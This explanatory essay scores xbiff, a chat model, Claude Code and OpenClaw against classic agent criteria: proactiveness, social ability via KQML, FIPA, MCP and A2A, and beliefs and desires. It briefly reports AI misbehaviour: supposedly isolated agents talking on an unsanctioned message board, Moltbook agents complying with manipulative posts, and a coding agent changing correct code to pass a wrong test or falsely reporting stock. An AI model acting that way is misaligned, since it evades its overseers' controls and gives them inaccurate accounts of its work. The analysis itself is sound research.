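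"Own agenda" doesn't appear in the table because it can go with any of the three, provided the system also meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions about acting over time. Castelfranchi's goal autonomy is a stricter requirement than anything on the 1995 list. An agent that oversteps its authority while struggling with a hard task is also a separate case, because it is usually still pursuing the goal it was given.

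### Marks for the four systems

Under the strict reading of proactiveness, a system scores "yes" only if it starts work that nobody requested. A system that only chooses its own steps in requested work scores "in part".

| System | Chooses subgoals | Helps unasked | Proactiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | No | No | No |
| Chat model without tools | Only in planning a reply | No | No |
| Claude Code | Yes | Only during a turn | In part |
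| OpenClaw | Yes | Only if the checklist leaves room for it | In part |

Xbiff alerts its user to new mail without being asked each time, but its designers specified both the event and the response. It would pass Franklin and Graesser's test for the same reason a thermostat does.

The chat model can suggest something the developer didn't ask for, such as a better title for an essay. Someone who counts suggestions as initiative could score it "in part" on proactiveness. But it can't start anything, or carry out a step and build on the result.

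Claude Code may well notice and mention an unrelated bug while it works, which is a small form of unasked help. Scheduling it to look for bugs every hour doesn't by itself raise its proactiveness score, because whoever wrote the schedule specified both the trigger and the response.

OpenClaw's mark depends on one line of its default heartbeat prompt, which tells the model not to infer tasks from old conversations. This sensibly guards against false alarms, but it also rules out an obvious way to offer help unasked. If the checklist says "tell me if the conference replies", the user has already asked for that help. An item like "look through my inbox for anything I'd want to deal with today" requires the model to decide what matters, and the mark could rise to "yes" if OpenClaw passed the test with planted needs.

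Dots might earn a "yes" on the same test. So far, the public evidence for them is mostly OpenAI's descriptions and demonstrations, including the forgotten invoice. A scorer would also need to know how many unwanted suggestions that tester received.

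## Scoring social ability

Social ability is about how an agent deals with parties other than its user. A scorer has to choose between the 1995 version, which requires a communication language, and Wooldridge's later one, which requires negotiation and cooperation. A 1990s program that answered queries about share prices in a formal language could pass the first version and fail the second. A language model that negotiates well in English could pass the second and fail the first, if the scorer insists on a formal language.

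### Messages in the 1990s

One of the best-known formal languages was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *The KQML Language*, written by KQML's developers, explains that an agent wraps the content of a message in an outer layer, like a letter in an envelope. The sender can write the content in any notation, and KQML software only needs to find where the content begins and ends. The outer layer can name the receiver, the notation and the ontology, an agreed vocabulary that defines terms such as "price".

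The first word of the outer layer is the performative, which gives the message's purpose. The idea comes from speech-act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to come", for example, makes a promise by saying so. In KQML, a query about the price of IBM shares gets a single answer if the performative is "ask-one", and a new message whenever the price changes if it is "monitor".

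The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities, tried to standardize this approach. Its message format has fields that identify the conversation and set a reply deadline. A separate library, which FIPA made a standard in 2002, defines 22 acts a message can perform, including "request", "refuse", "propose" and "accept-proposal". An agent has to support only one of them, "not-understood". A program that replied "not-understood" to every message would meet this minimum, so support for a language is not proof of social ability.

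### What FIPA's "inform" means

FIPA defined each act by what the sender believes and what it is trying to achieve. Suppose a seller's agent, i, informs a buyer's agent, j, that pears are in stock. Call that statement φ. The definition has two parts:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that the seller believes pears are in stock. The rest of the precondition is that the seller doesn't already believe that the buyer has a firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif) view on the matter. The intended effect is that the buyer comes to believe pears are in stock. FIPA doesn't guarantee this effect, because the buyer may not trust the seller. The message entitles the buyer to conclude only that the seller believes pears are in stock and wants the buyer to believe it.

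Several other acts reduce to "inform". An agent that sends "agree" informs the other party that it intends to do something, perhaps once a condition holds. Formally, a seller that agrees to deliver pears is reporting an intention, so it breaks no rule about the message if it changes its mind an hour later.

These definitions suit cooperative agents better than competing ones. FIPA's standard excludes cases where an agent might not want to be sincere. In a note about future extensions, FIPA also admitted that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids. For example, an agent might bid one price while ready to accept another.

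The condition about what the receiver knows is also a problem. A pilot who reads an instruction back to air traffic control couldn't use "inform", because the controller plainly knows the instruction already. Singh (2018) criticises this condition in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* but overstates it, writing that the sender must believe that the receiver doesn't know the content. FIPA requires only that the sender not believe that the receiver does know, and the sender doesn't have to find out.

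### Nobody outside can check a belief

Suppose the seller's agent informs the buyer that pears are in stock when its own database shows none. Deciding whether it has broken FIPA's rule requires establishing what it believed. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, called this the conformance testing problem. Checking a message's format is trivial, but checking that a program respects the message's meaning requires a way to attribute beliefs and intentions to the program. He wrote that nobody understood how to do that for the kind of mental state FIPA used. In his slides, Singh calls compliance "impossible under mentalism", the practice of defining messages by mental states.

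Wooldridge proposed a small language as a proof of concept. Its four performatives are to inform, to ask whether something is true, to commit to an action, and to refrain from one. He replaced belief with a technical notion of knowledge. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system that the agent can't tell apart from the present one, given its memory and its position in its program. Anyone who has the programs can then try to prove that an agent informs others only of what it knows.

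The method is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because the proof would have to cover a very large neural network. The standard is also strict. If the agent's transcript could contain the same stock figure when the warehouse was empty, the agent doesn't know that pears are in stock, even if they are.

The seller's owner can use a simpler test and compare the message with the log. If the stock tool returned zero and the agent then wrote that pears were available, it gave a false report, whatever it believed. The objection still holds for the buyer and anyone else who can't see the log. Whether a language model has beliefs at all is a matter for the mentalistic criteria.

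### Protocols for language-model agents

The current protocols mostly avoid the problem by not defining what messages mean. According to AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as a way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

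The July 2026 version made the protocol stateless. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A server that needs to keep information between calls can give the model a reference to pass back with the next call. A buyer's agent negotiating through such a server might therefore have to keep track of a quote number itself. FIPA's format, by contrast, had a field that tied each message to its conversation.

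Other protocols connect agents to each other, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* classified nine open-source protocols and found that every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample keeps a record of the session and mixes free text with structured data. No universal standard had emerged. The paper predicts short-term pressure towards protocols that handle both tools and other agents. In the long term it predicts several layers of protocol, because a single protocol is unlikely to be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt all at once.

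| | Connects | Standardises | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | Agents to agents | The outer layer and a set of performatives | Content language and ontology |
| FIPA ACL | Agents to agents | Message fields, and 22 acts defined by beliefs and intentions | Content language and ontology |
| MCP | Agents to tools and data | The format of calls and how to find out what a server offers | What a tool is for and when to use it, usually in plain language |
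| A2A and similar protocols | Agents to agents | How messages travel and how a session continues | What the agents ask for and agree to, often in plain language |

MCP's narrower aims make conformance easy to test. The project publishes results, and the official Ruby kit reached version 1.0 with a 100% pass rate, according to Model Context Protocol. This is good evidence that software built with the kit will connect, but the tests don't measure whether an agent using it tells the truth.

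A scorer can easily mistake MCP support for social ability. A call to a search engine is an action in the environment, like the softbot's Unix commands, because the search engine has no goals of its own. Some MCP servers connect to another agent, so the scorer needs to check what each server connects to.

### One price request, written twice

FIPA illustrates its call for proposals, "cfp", with an order for plums. Here is a similar message, slightly simplified, in which a buyer asks a seller for an offer on 200 crates of pears at under 8 euros a crate:

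```
(cfp
  :sender buyer
  :receiver seller
  :content "((action seller (sell pear 200))
             (any ?x (and (= (price pear) ?x) (< ?x 8))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology fruit-market
  :reply-with pears-1)
```

A language-model agent could make the same request through an MCP tool that passes messages to the seller. Leaving out the metadata about the client, the call might look like this:

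```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "message_seller",
            "arguments": {"text": "Could you quote us for 200 crates
              of pears, at under 8 euros a crate?"}}}
```

The first message doesn't mention crates or euros, so the seller has to get both from the "fruit-market" ontology. A seller using a different ontology could read the 200 as kilos. The second message needs no shared ontology. The buyer can add details nobody planned for, such as that it wants delivery to two addresses or that bruised fruit is fine. It can also send the same text to a human.

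But ordinary software can't determine the purpose of the second message, because the method is "tools/call" whether the agent is asking for a quote, placing an order or cancelling one. With FIPA messages, a company that wants a person to approve every order could write a simple rule that stops each "accept-proposal" and lets each "cfp" through. With plain text, the company would need another model to read each message and decide whether "200 at 8 works for us" is an order. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of "a car is coming", which can convey information, a warning or an order.

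Software can also check a reply in the first style more easily. It can confirm that the reply is a proposal, that it answers request "pears-1" and that the price is under 8. In the second style, software can check the outer format, but an answer like "we could probably do something around 8" has to be interpreted.

Agents can combine the two styles. La Malfa and colleagues favour structured messages for routine exchanges and natural language for opening a conversation or sorting out errors. Two of the nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* let agents negotiate a format at runtime.

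English should count as "some kind of" communication language. It is prone to ambiguity, as Bădică and colleagues point out, but the 1995 wording requires only interaction, and English lets agents interact about far more subjects than a fixed vocabulary does. A scorer who instead requires messages with explicit purposes will fail most current agents on this point alone, and should note that requirement next to the score.

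### Others with their own goals

If English counts as the communication language, the first version of the criterion is easy to pass. The harder version requires the other party to have different goals. In many systems built from several language models, though, every agent works on the same user's task, so benevolence, the assumption that agents' goals never conflict, is true by design.

Some of these systems involve no interaction. One common method runs the same model several times and takes the most common answer. If each run is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The improvement requires no messages between the runs. La Malfa and colleagues say that combining independent models may sometimes suit a problem better than a multi-agent system. A scorer who sees a group outperform a single agent should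 therefore compare the group with the same number of independent runs.

A direct test of social ability needs counterparts with hidden goals. Suppose an evaluator has the system buy pears from two sellers. The first is short of cash and would accept 7 euros a crate for payment today, or 9 for payment next month. The second would accept 8 either way. The buyer doesn't care when it pays and isn't told the sellers' terms. A script that always offers 8 for payment next month will close the second deal and lose the first. A buyer with social ability would find out the first seller's preference by asking or from its replies, then offer 7 today. The evaluator should run the test many times with different hidden goals, because a model could offer early payment out of habit.

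### Is the cooperation scripted?

La Malfa and colleagues deny that language models have native social behaviour, mainly because developers usually write the cooperation into the system. For example, a prompt tells one model to act as programmer and another as reviewer, and an orchestrator (a controlling program or model) decides which model goes next and passes the outputs along. They also argue that models trained alone do badly at theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend.

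They add that the agents rarely act at the same time. In most of these systems, each agent waits its turn in a fixed sequence, or several run in parallel without dealing with each other. Such an agent can't decide when to speak, or get an answer while it is busy with something else, as people do by email. They found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly treat asynchronous interaction, while a separate reading list has more than 1,400 papers on groups of language models. They don't say that they checked all 1,400, so the two counts don't give a reliable percentage, but it is fair to say that there were few such works. Research on asynchronous interaction has grown since, including Async-RBench, the October 2026 test in which subagents report back at different times.

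One of the 22 is a good counterexample to the claim that these systems can't be social. This 2022 program played at a human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It combined a language model with a separate component for strategic reasoning. A scorer could reasonably give the whole program a "yes" for social ability, but the language model alone might not earn one.

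Some of the evidence for the other side comes from models several generations behind those in use now. CAMEL, a 2023 system that La Malfa and colleagues discuss, had two models prompt each other to solve a task. The models sometimes swapped roles by accident, repeated instructions or got stuck in endless exchanges.

The argument also relies too much on how a system was set up as evidence of what it can do. A new employee gets a job description and a manager who assigns the work, but that doesn't show that the employee lacks social ability. An agent's social ability should be judged by how it copes when the other party does something its role description doesn't cover. Similarly, a model trained alone may still have learned a lot about cooperation, because it learned from text that people wrote, much of it to persuade, bargain with or help each other.

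One objection La Malfa and colleagues discuss is that orchestrators are enough to build complex systems. This may be true, but it concerns usefulness, and a tightly scripted group of agents can be very useful and still deserve a low mark for social ability. Another is that some researchers believe language models have theory of mind. They call the arguments for this strong "but mostly empirical", which is an odd criticism because whether a model can infer beliefs is an empirical question.

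The position paper also cites several projects that fine-tuned models for multi-agent work, and argues that fine-tuning isn't enough unless the main training includes cooperation and competition. It offers no experiment to support this. Its claim that models train alone describes developers' choices in 2025, so anyone repeating it should check how the developer trained the particular model.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a July evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cooperate only when an orchestrator makes them. But the agents probably had similar goals, so it is better evidence of cooperation than of negotiation with a party whose goals differ.

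### What coordination failures show

Groups of language models often fail because of how their members work together. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, as finding that 37% of failures came from agents working at cross purposes or coordinating badly.

The 37% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often coordination fails. If a system fails on 10% of its tasks and 37% of those failures are due to coordination, coordination causes failure in fewer than 4 tasks in 100. If the system fails on 60%, coordination causes failure in about 22 in 100. A scorer also needs the overall failure rate, and ideally the failure rate of one agent doing the same tasks alone.

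Coordination failures don't prove that a system lacks social ability, since human teams misunderstand each other too. A system that negotiates successfully in most trials but sometimes misreads the other side has the ability, though it is unreliable. Failing every time the other agent's goal differs from the system's own would be much stronger evidence that the ability is missing.

### Replies on Moltbook

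Two studies found that agents hardly conversed on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, although it looks like a good place to observe agents with different owners.

| | Li | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 14 days | 9 days |
| Comments that reply directly to a post, not to another comment | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Reciprocity | 1.09% | 4.1% |

Reciprocity is roughly how often an agent that receives a comment from another agent also comments on that agent's posts. Li linked each commenter to the agent that wrote the post and found that only 371 pairs of agents were linked in both directions. Those pairs account for 742 of 68,207 links, or 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in typical human social networks. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that no thread went more than four levels deep, whereas human threads on Reddit go past ten. About half of all comments were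 copies of a template.

Li presents the low reciprocity as a finding about autonomous agents, but the network includes everyone who commented, however Li's timing method classified them. Four accounts, which Li thinks one person ran, wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all on a single day. Such spam creates many one-way links. Some replies must also be missing from the network, because 39% of the comments had no author's name. If the names were missing at random and each link depended on one comment, the true reciprocity would be about 1.8%, which is still very low. The second study's 4.1% is also low.

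The platform may explain much of this. Moltbook's agents woke every few hours and looked at what was new, and 86% of first contacts came from new posts in the feed. An agent that sees new posts but not replies to its own comments can't keep up a conversation, however socially able the model is. The human figure also covers social networks in general, and people on a forum of strangers may return comments less often. So the data are good evidence that these deployments had little social interaction, and weaker evidence that the models were incapable of it.

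Zhang and colleagues' analysis of how agents responded to manipulative posts is more informative about the models. Many of these posts took the form of philosophical "awakening". Agents joined in the philosophy in 17.0% of responses, were defensive in 7.5% and complied in 4.9%. Dealing with others who have their own goals includes recognising when those goals are hostile, but the agents more often treated the attack as an interesting topic. Humans could also post through these accounts, so some of the responses may not be the agents' own.

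### Marks for the four systems

These marks are based on the 1995 wording, and English counts as a communication language. A system scores "yes" only if, as configured, it interacts with agents outside itself. It scores "in part" if it exchanges messages only with people, or with other agents only under certain settings.

| System | Exchanges messages with | Deals with others' goals | Social ability |
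|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | Nobody | No | No |
| Chat model without tools | Whoever writes the input | Can negotiate in text if somebody sets it up | In part |
| Claude Code | Its user, and any subagents it starts | Rarely needs to | In part |
| OpenClaw | Its owner, and other people's agents if the owner connects them | Possible, with little evidence so far | In part |

Xbiff raises a flag for its user, which a very lenient scorer could count as communication. But the flag can convey only one message, and the user can respond only by clicking.

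The chat model's score for social ability depends on the words "possibly humans" in the 1995 definition. Without those words, the model would score "no", because it can reach another agent only if a developer relays the messages. It might still do well in the pear test if a developer did relay them, and a scorer who wants to assess the model rather than its deployment should run that test.

Claude Code can start subagents and give them parts of a job. This is not enough for a "yes" on social ability, because the subagents work towards the same user's goal and are part of the system when a scorer assesses the whole deployment. The mark would rise to "yes" if someone connected Claude Code to agents that work for other people, such as a supplier's ordering agent.

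OpenClaw comes closest to scoring a "yes", because it uses the same messaging services as its owner's contacts, and many of Moltbook's agents ran on it. When its owner has it arrange a delivery with a shop's agent, it is dealing with a real counterpart. Under Wooldridge's stricter version, it would still have to show that it can find out what the shop wants and use that to reach a deal.

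## Scoring beliefs, desires and intentions

Beliefs are hard to check from outside, and this affects every score on the strong notion of agency, as it did FIPA's "inform". The strong notion covers systems "either conceptualised or implemented" in mental terms, and the two need separate tests. To test implementation, a scorer reads the program and looks for parts that store beliefs or intentions. To test conceptualisation, the scorer checks whether describing the system in mental terms helps people predict what it does.

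Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, point out that developers can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving it a data structure for each. A program can also contain a table called "beliefs" that has no effect on what it does.

Wooldridge and Jennings also divide the mental terms into information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, which concern how the world is, and pro-attitudes, such as desire, intention and commitment, which guide action. They suggest that an agent needs at least one of each, so evidence that a system has beliefs covers only half of the criterion.

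### How a 1990s program stores its beliefs

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, described a small language called AGENT-0 in which every agent has a database of beliefs and a database of commitments. A clock starts the same cycle at regular intervals:

1. The agent reads its new messages and adds any facts in them to its beliefs. If a new fact contradicts an old one, the program deletes the old one. Shoham calls these agents "completely gullible" because they believe whatever anyone tells them.
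2. The program updates the commitments, each of which pairs an action with the agent it is owed to. It removes any that the new beliefs have made impossible or that the requester has cancelled. It adds a new one only if the developer's rules allow it, the agent is capable of the action, and the agent hasn't committed itself to refrain from it.
3. The agent carries out the commitments that are due.

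AGENT-0 has no desires, because Shoham deliberately left motivation out. A scorer who requires beliefs, desires and intentions would therefore fail AGENT-0, even though Wooldridge and Jennings cite it when they introduce the strong notion of agency.

Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store all three, and their air-traffic example gives a reason for each. The system needs beliefs because only some aircraft report the wind, and only at some times and places, so it has to store past reports. It needs desires because it has several objectives that may conflict, such as landing one flight at exactly 19:00 and getting the most use out of the runway. Intentions record the course of action it has chosen. Without them, the system would have to work out the whole landing order again every time the wind changed, and the wind could change again during the calculation.

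In practice, the developer writes a library of plans. Each plan lists the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and its steps. When the program adopts a plan, it puts the plan on a stack, and that stack is the intention. Rao and Georgeff's program was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995, with up to 80 agents running at once. A scorer could have read the current beliefs and intentions of any of them.

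### The same items in a language-model agent

Suppose an assistant is arranging a trip to a conference in Paris, and a message arrives saying that the conference has moved to Rome.

| | BDI program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conference is | One entry, in which "Rome" replaces "Paris" | The transcript contains both, and the model has to work out which is current |
| The aim of attending | An entry in a list of goals | The user's request, or a summary of it |
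| The plan to fly to Paris | The program drops it, if the developer made the venue a condition | A line in a file or transcript, until the model changes it |
| General knowledge of travel | Plans that the developer wrote | The model's weights |

The language-model agent may well handle the change better, and it might think of cancelling the Paris hotel even if no developer had planned for that. But nothing in the scaffold guarantees that the old belief disappears. Bădică and colleagues compare language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which had a "Tell" operation that permanently revised the stored facts. The nearest equivalent for a language model is retraining, which is expensive and changes the model in other ways.

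An agent's notes might still count as an implementation of beliefs if they meet Shoham's three conditions. There must be a precise theory of the mental term that roughly matches its everyday meaning, the component must conform to that theory, and the theory must be of real use in analysing or designing the machine. Otherwise, he says, one might as well swap the labels "belief" and "commitment".

A scorer can test a notes file against these conditions by editing it. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" should change what the agent books, and adding "Rome" without deleting "Paris" should lead the system to remove one of them. A typical notes file could pass the first test, but it would pass the second only if the model happened to remove the contradiction, since nothing in a text file prevents one. So the notes influence behaviour as beliefs do, but no part of the program treats them as beliefs.

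Hybrid systems can pass the implementation test. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) connects a language model to BDI agents through KQML. When a person types a request, the model translates it into a KQML message. A "tell" message adds a belief to the agent's store, and an "achieve" message adds a goal. The agent's own plans then determine what it does, and the model translates its reply into English. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent called giacomo to build a house, and giacomo held an auction to choose the builders.

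Bădică and colleagues describe ChatBDI as a system in which the language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions. Its developers say instead that the BDI agent makes the decisions and the model supplies the language. This affects the scoring because, on the developers' account, the older BDI technology rather than the language model satisfies the strong notion of agency.

Other hybrids give the model a larger role. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) use language models to write new plans for BDI agents. NatBDI, which Bădică and colleagues also discuss, keeps its beliefs and plans in ordinary language and uses a model to judge whether the current beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. Stored text can therefore count as beliefs, provided that the program handles it as beliefs.

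### When a mental description is useful

The idea behind "conceptualised" comes largely from Dennett's intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, for example to predict that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, for example to predict that a typewriter bell will ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, we attribute information and goals to the thing and predict that it will do whatever is rational given them.

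Dennett's main example is a chess computer. The best ones had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett claimed only that people can predict the computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, and thought it beside the point whether it "really" has them.

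McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, adds that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, a person who believes that a program's tests pass would stop running them, say they pass if asked, and move on to work that depends on them. If a coding agent does all of that, the claim that it believes the tests pass is legitimate.

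McCarthy argues that describing a program in terms of mental states such as beliefs can be useful even to someone who has the complete program. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow, and its current state is usually hard to observe. It may also be easier to fix a fault by identifying a false belief and then looking for its cause in the code. All of this applies to language models, whose developers have all the weights but can't predict a reply by reading them.

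But a mental description can be consistent with the facts and still be useless, as in Shoham's example of a light switch. One can describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. This description fits everything the switch does, but "it does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This definition excludes the light switch, but applying it to other systems requires comparing descriptions.

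### Testing the description against a simpler rule

The comparison can work like this:

1. The scorer writes down the beliefs and goals that seem to fit the system, and what they imply it will do in a new situation.
2. The scorer writes down the simplest rule that fits everything the system has done so far, and what the rule implies.
3. The scorer sets up situations where the two predictions differ, and runs each one several times.
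4. The description with more correct predictions wins. In a tie, the simpler rule wins.

Scorers have to make their predictions before they see the results, because otherwise they could explain any result by revising the beliefs they attributed to the agent. Dennett observes that when somebody behaves unexpectedly, we first revise our view of what they knew or wanted, and only later question whether they are rational.

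A simple rule can predict xbiff's behavior better than a mental description. The mental description might be that xbiff wants its user to read new mail and believes that some is waiting. The rule is that xbiff raises its flag when the mailbox file grows and lowers it after a mouse click. If the user clicks the flag without reading the mail, the mental description implies that the flag will stay up, but it goes down, as the rule implies.

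In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The mental description is that the agent wants the login code to work and acts on what it has learned about why the tests fail. The rule-based description is that it edits the file named in the request until the tests pass.

| Situation | Mental description | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a bug | Edits auth.ts | Edits auth.ts |
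| The tests fail because the database is switched off | Starts the database or reports the problem | Edits auth.ts |
| All the tests already pass | Reports that there is nothing to fix | Edits nothing |
| A test contradicts the written specification | Questions the test | Edits auth.ts to satisfy the test |

Only the second and fourth situations separate the two. Suppose the agent leaves the code alone in 18 of 20 runs with the database off. The mental description then clearly predicts the agent's behavior better than this rule does. But a better rule, such as that the agent does whatever the error message suggests, might predict it just as well. To test this rule, the scorer could plant an error message that points to the wrong file, along with a log that shows the real cause. The result always depends on which rival rules the scorer has thought of, so the record should list them next to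 the mark.

In the fourth situation, an agent that changes correct code to satisfy a wrong test may still be best described in mental terms, but as wanting the tests to pass rather than the login to work.

### Does one belief explain many answers?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar, large experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

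If a model has a belief about a patient, one number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call the number z, the degree of belief that the patient has the disease, and assume that the model decides according to

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where α sets the belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and β sets how sharply it switches. Suppose missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The model should then test whenever z is above 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, by the same reasoning that sets the threshold for an assistant's false alarms. If β is 2, a model with a belief of 50% says yes 80% of the time, and one with a belief of 20% says yes 20% of the time. If β is 8, those figures become more than 99% and less than 1%.

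Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even in an area not used to fit the formula.

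The results also bear on the common argument that language models lack beliefs because they contradict themselves. A model might put an event at 60% and then refuse to bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is a good bet for anyone who thinks the event is more than one-third likely. Smolin and Wilder found much less of this inconsistency in the most capable models. Some of the weaker models seemed to have a single underlying belief but, as people also do, to convert it inconsistently into numbers and decisions.

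The experiment has two limits as evidence for the strong notion. First, a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would do perfectly, so passing alone doesn't show that a system has beliefs. The language model has a stronger case than the spreadsheet because it did this for patients, games and experiments, from requests in ordinary language. Second, many of the requests specified the costs or the odds. In those cases the researchers supplied the goals, so the study is much better evidence for beliefs than for desires.

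### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers think successful prediction is not enough to show that a system has a goal. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, note that we may say a forest fire desires to consume everything around it, though it only behaves as if it does. In their view, a system must be able to represent a goal to genuinely pursue it.

To look for representations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If a probe can separate true sentences from false ones, the model may be keeping track of which sentences it takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for calling such a signal a belief:

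- **Accuracy.** The signal is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It treats related sentences consistently, for instance by not rating a sentence and its negation as both likely.
- **Uniformity.** It works the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Coherence is not enough because a probe could rate every sentence containing "not" as false and every other sentence as true. It would never rate a sentence and its simple negation as both true, but it would only be detecting the word "not".

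Recent probes do well on accuracy and fairly well on uniformity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained on plain text and then applied to chat-format text. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranked the true one higher 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B. But the paper acknowledges that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Most true statements are also plausible, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

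*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) rules out some of these simpler explanations. It describes a signal for whether a passage is coherent, which is weak or absent when text enters the model, strengthens through the layers, and predicts the model's later judgement. Sentence length and word choice could not explain this signal. The paper does not call it a concept of impossibility, because that would also require evidence from other models and new systems of rules, and proof that the signal helps cause the judgement.

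To show that a signal plays a causal role, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's researchers did this for a simple plan in 2025. They gave a Claude model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that a model can choose an ending and then write towards it. But the plan covered only one line of verse, whereas the intentions Rao and Georgeff described had to last through a whole landing sequence.

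Desires are harder to find. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposes that a belief is a part of the model's state that depends strongly on what the agent has observed, while a desire is a part that doesn't depend on those observations but strongly predicts what the agent does. In the coding example, a signal that changed when the database went down would be a candidate belief. A signal that stayed the same in all four situations and predicted whether the agent would question a wrong test would be a candidate desire.

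### Role play, and the case for beliefs

The strongest sceptical argument is that a language model is playing a part. On this view, which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan has defended, a chat model produces what a certain character would say, so its statements don't reveal beliefs of its own. Suppose a model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user returns to the same point in the game several times and asks what the object was, the model may name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, which suggests that it never chose one.

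This is persuasive about states that the model hasn't written down. It is less persuasive for an agent with a notes file, since a model that wrote "teapot" there before the game could look it up at the end. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons about a case, so one run can hold a belief that the underlying model doesn't generally have. The scorer should therefore attribute beliefs to a particular run of the system, with its transcript and files.

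*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also built a probe to separate false statements that people of a past era believed from other false statements. This probe detected something almost unrelated to what the truth probe detected. A model in a role may therefore represent what its character would accept separately from what is true, which counts against the idea that there is nothing behind the role.

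Defenders can also reject the demand for something behind the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder quote a summary of a view called interpretationism by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In work with Levinstein, one of the two researchers behind the four standards, Goldstein has also argued that language models' internal states meet important conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence on whether the models have stable dispositions to act as inconclusive.

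The two sides disagree mainly about whether successful prediction is enough. The word "conceptualised" in the 1995 definition requires only successful prediction, so a scorer can accept much of the role-play argument and still give a high mark. The 1995 criteria cannot determine whether the system has a mind.

### Marks for the four systems

A system scores "yes" if a description in terms of both beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour better than a simple rule does, or if its program stores both. It scores "in part" if only beliefs or only goals meet either condition.

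| System | Stores beliefs and goals as such | Mental description beats a simple rule | Mentalistic criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | No, only the mailbox size | No | No |
| Chat model without tools | No | For beliefs, if the model is capable; goals come mostly from the prompt | In part |
| Claude Code | No, plans and notes are text | Probably, for both | Yes |
| OpenClaw | No, the checklist is text | Probably, for what it does once awake | Yes |

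Claude Code's "yes" rests on a judgement that it would do better than the rule in the auth.ts test, and a scorer who needs a firm mark should run that test. Claude Code's plans and notes don't justify the "yes", because the scaffold doesn't treat them as intentions and beliefs.

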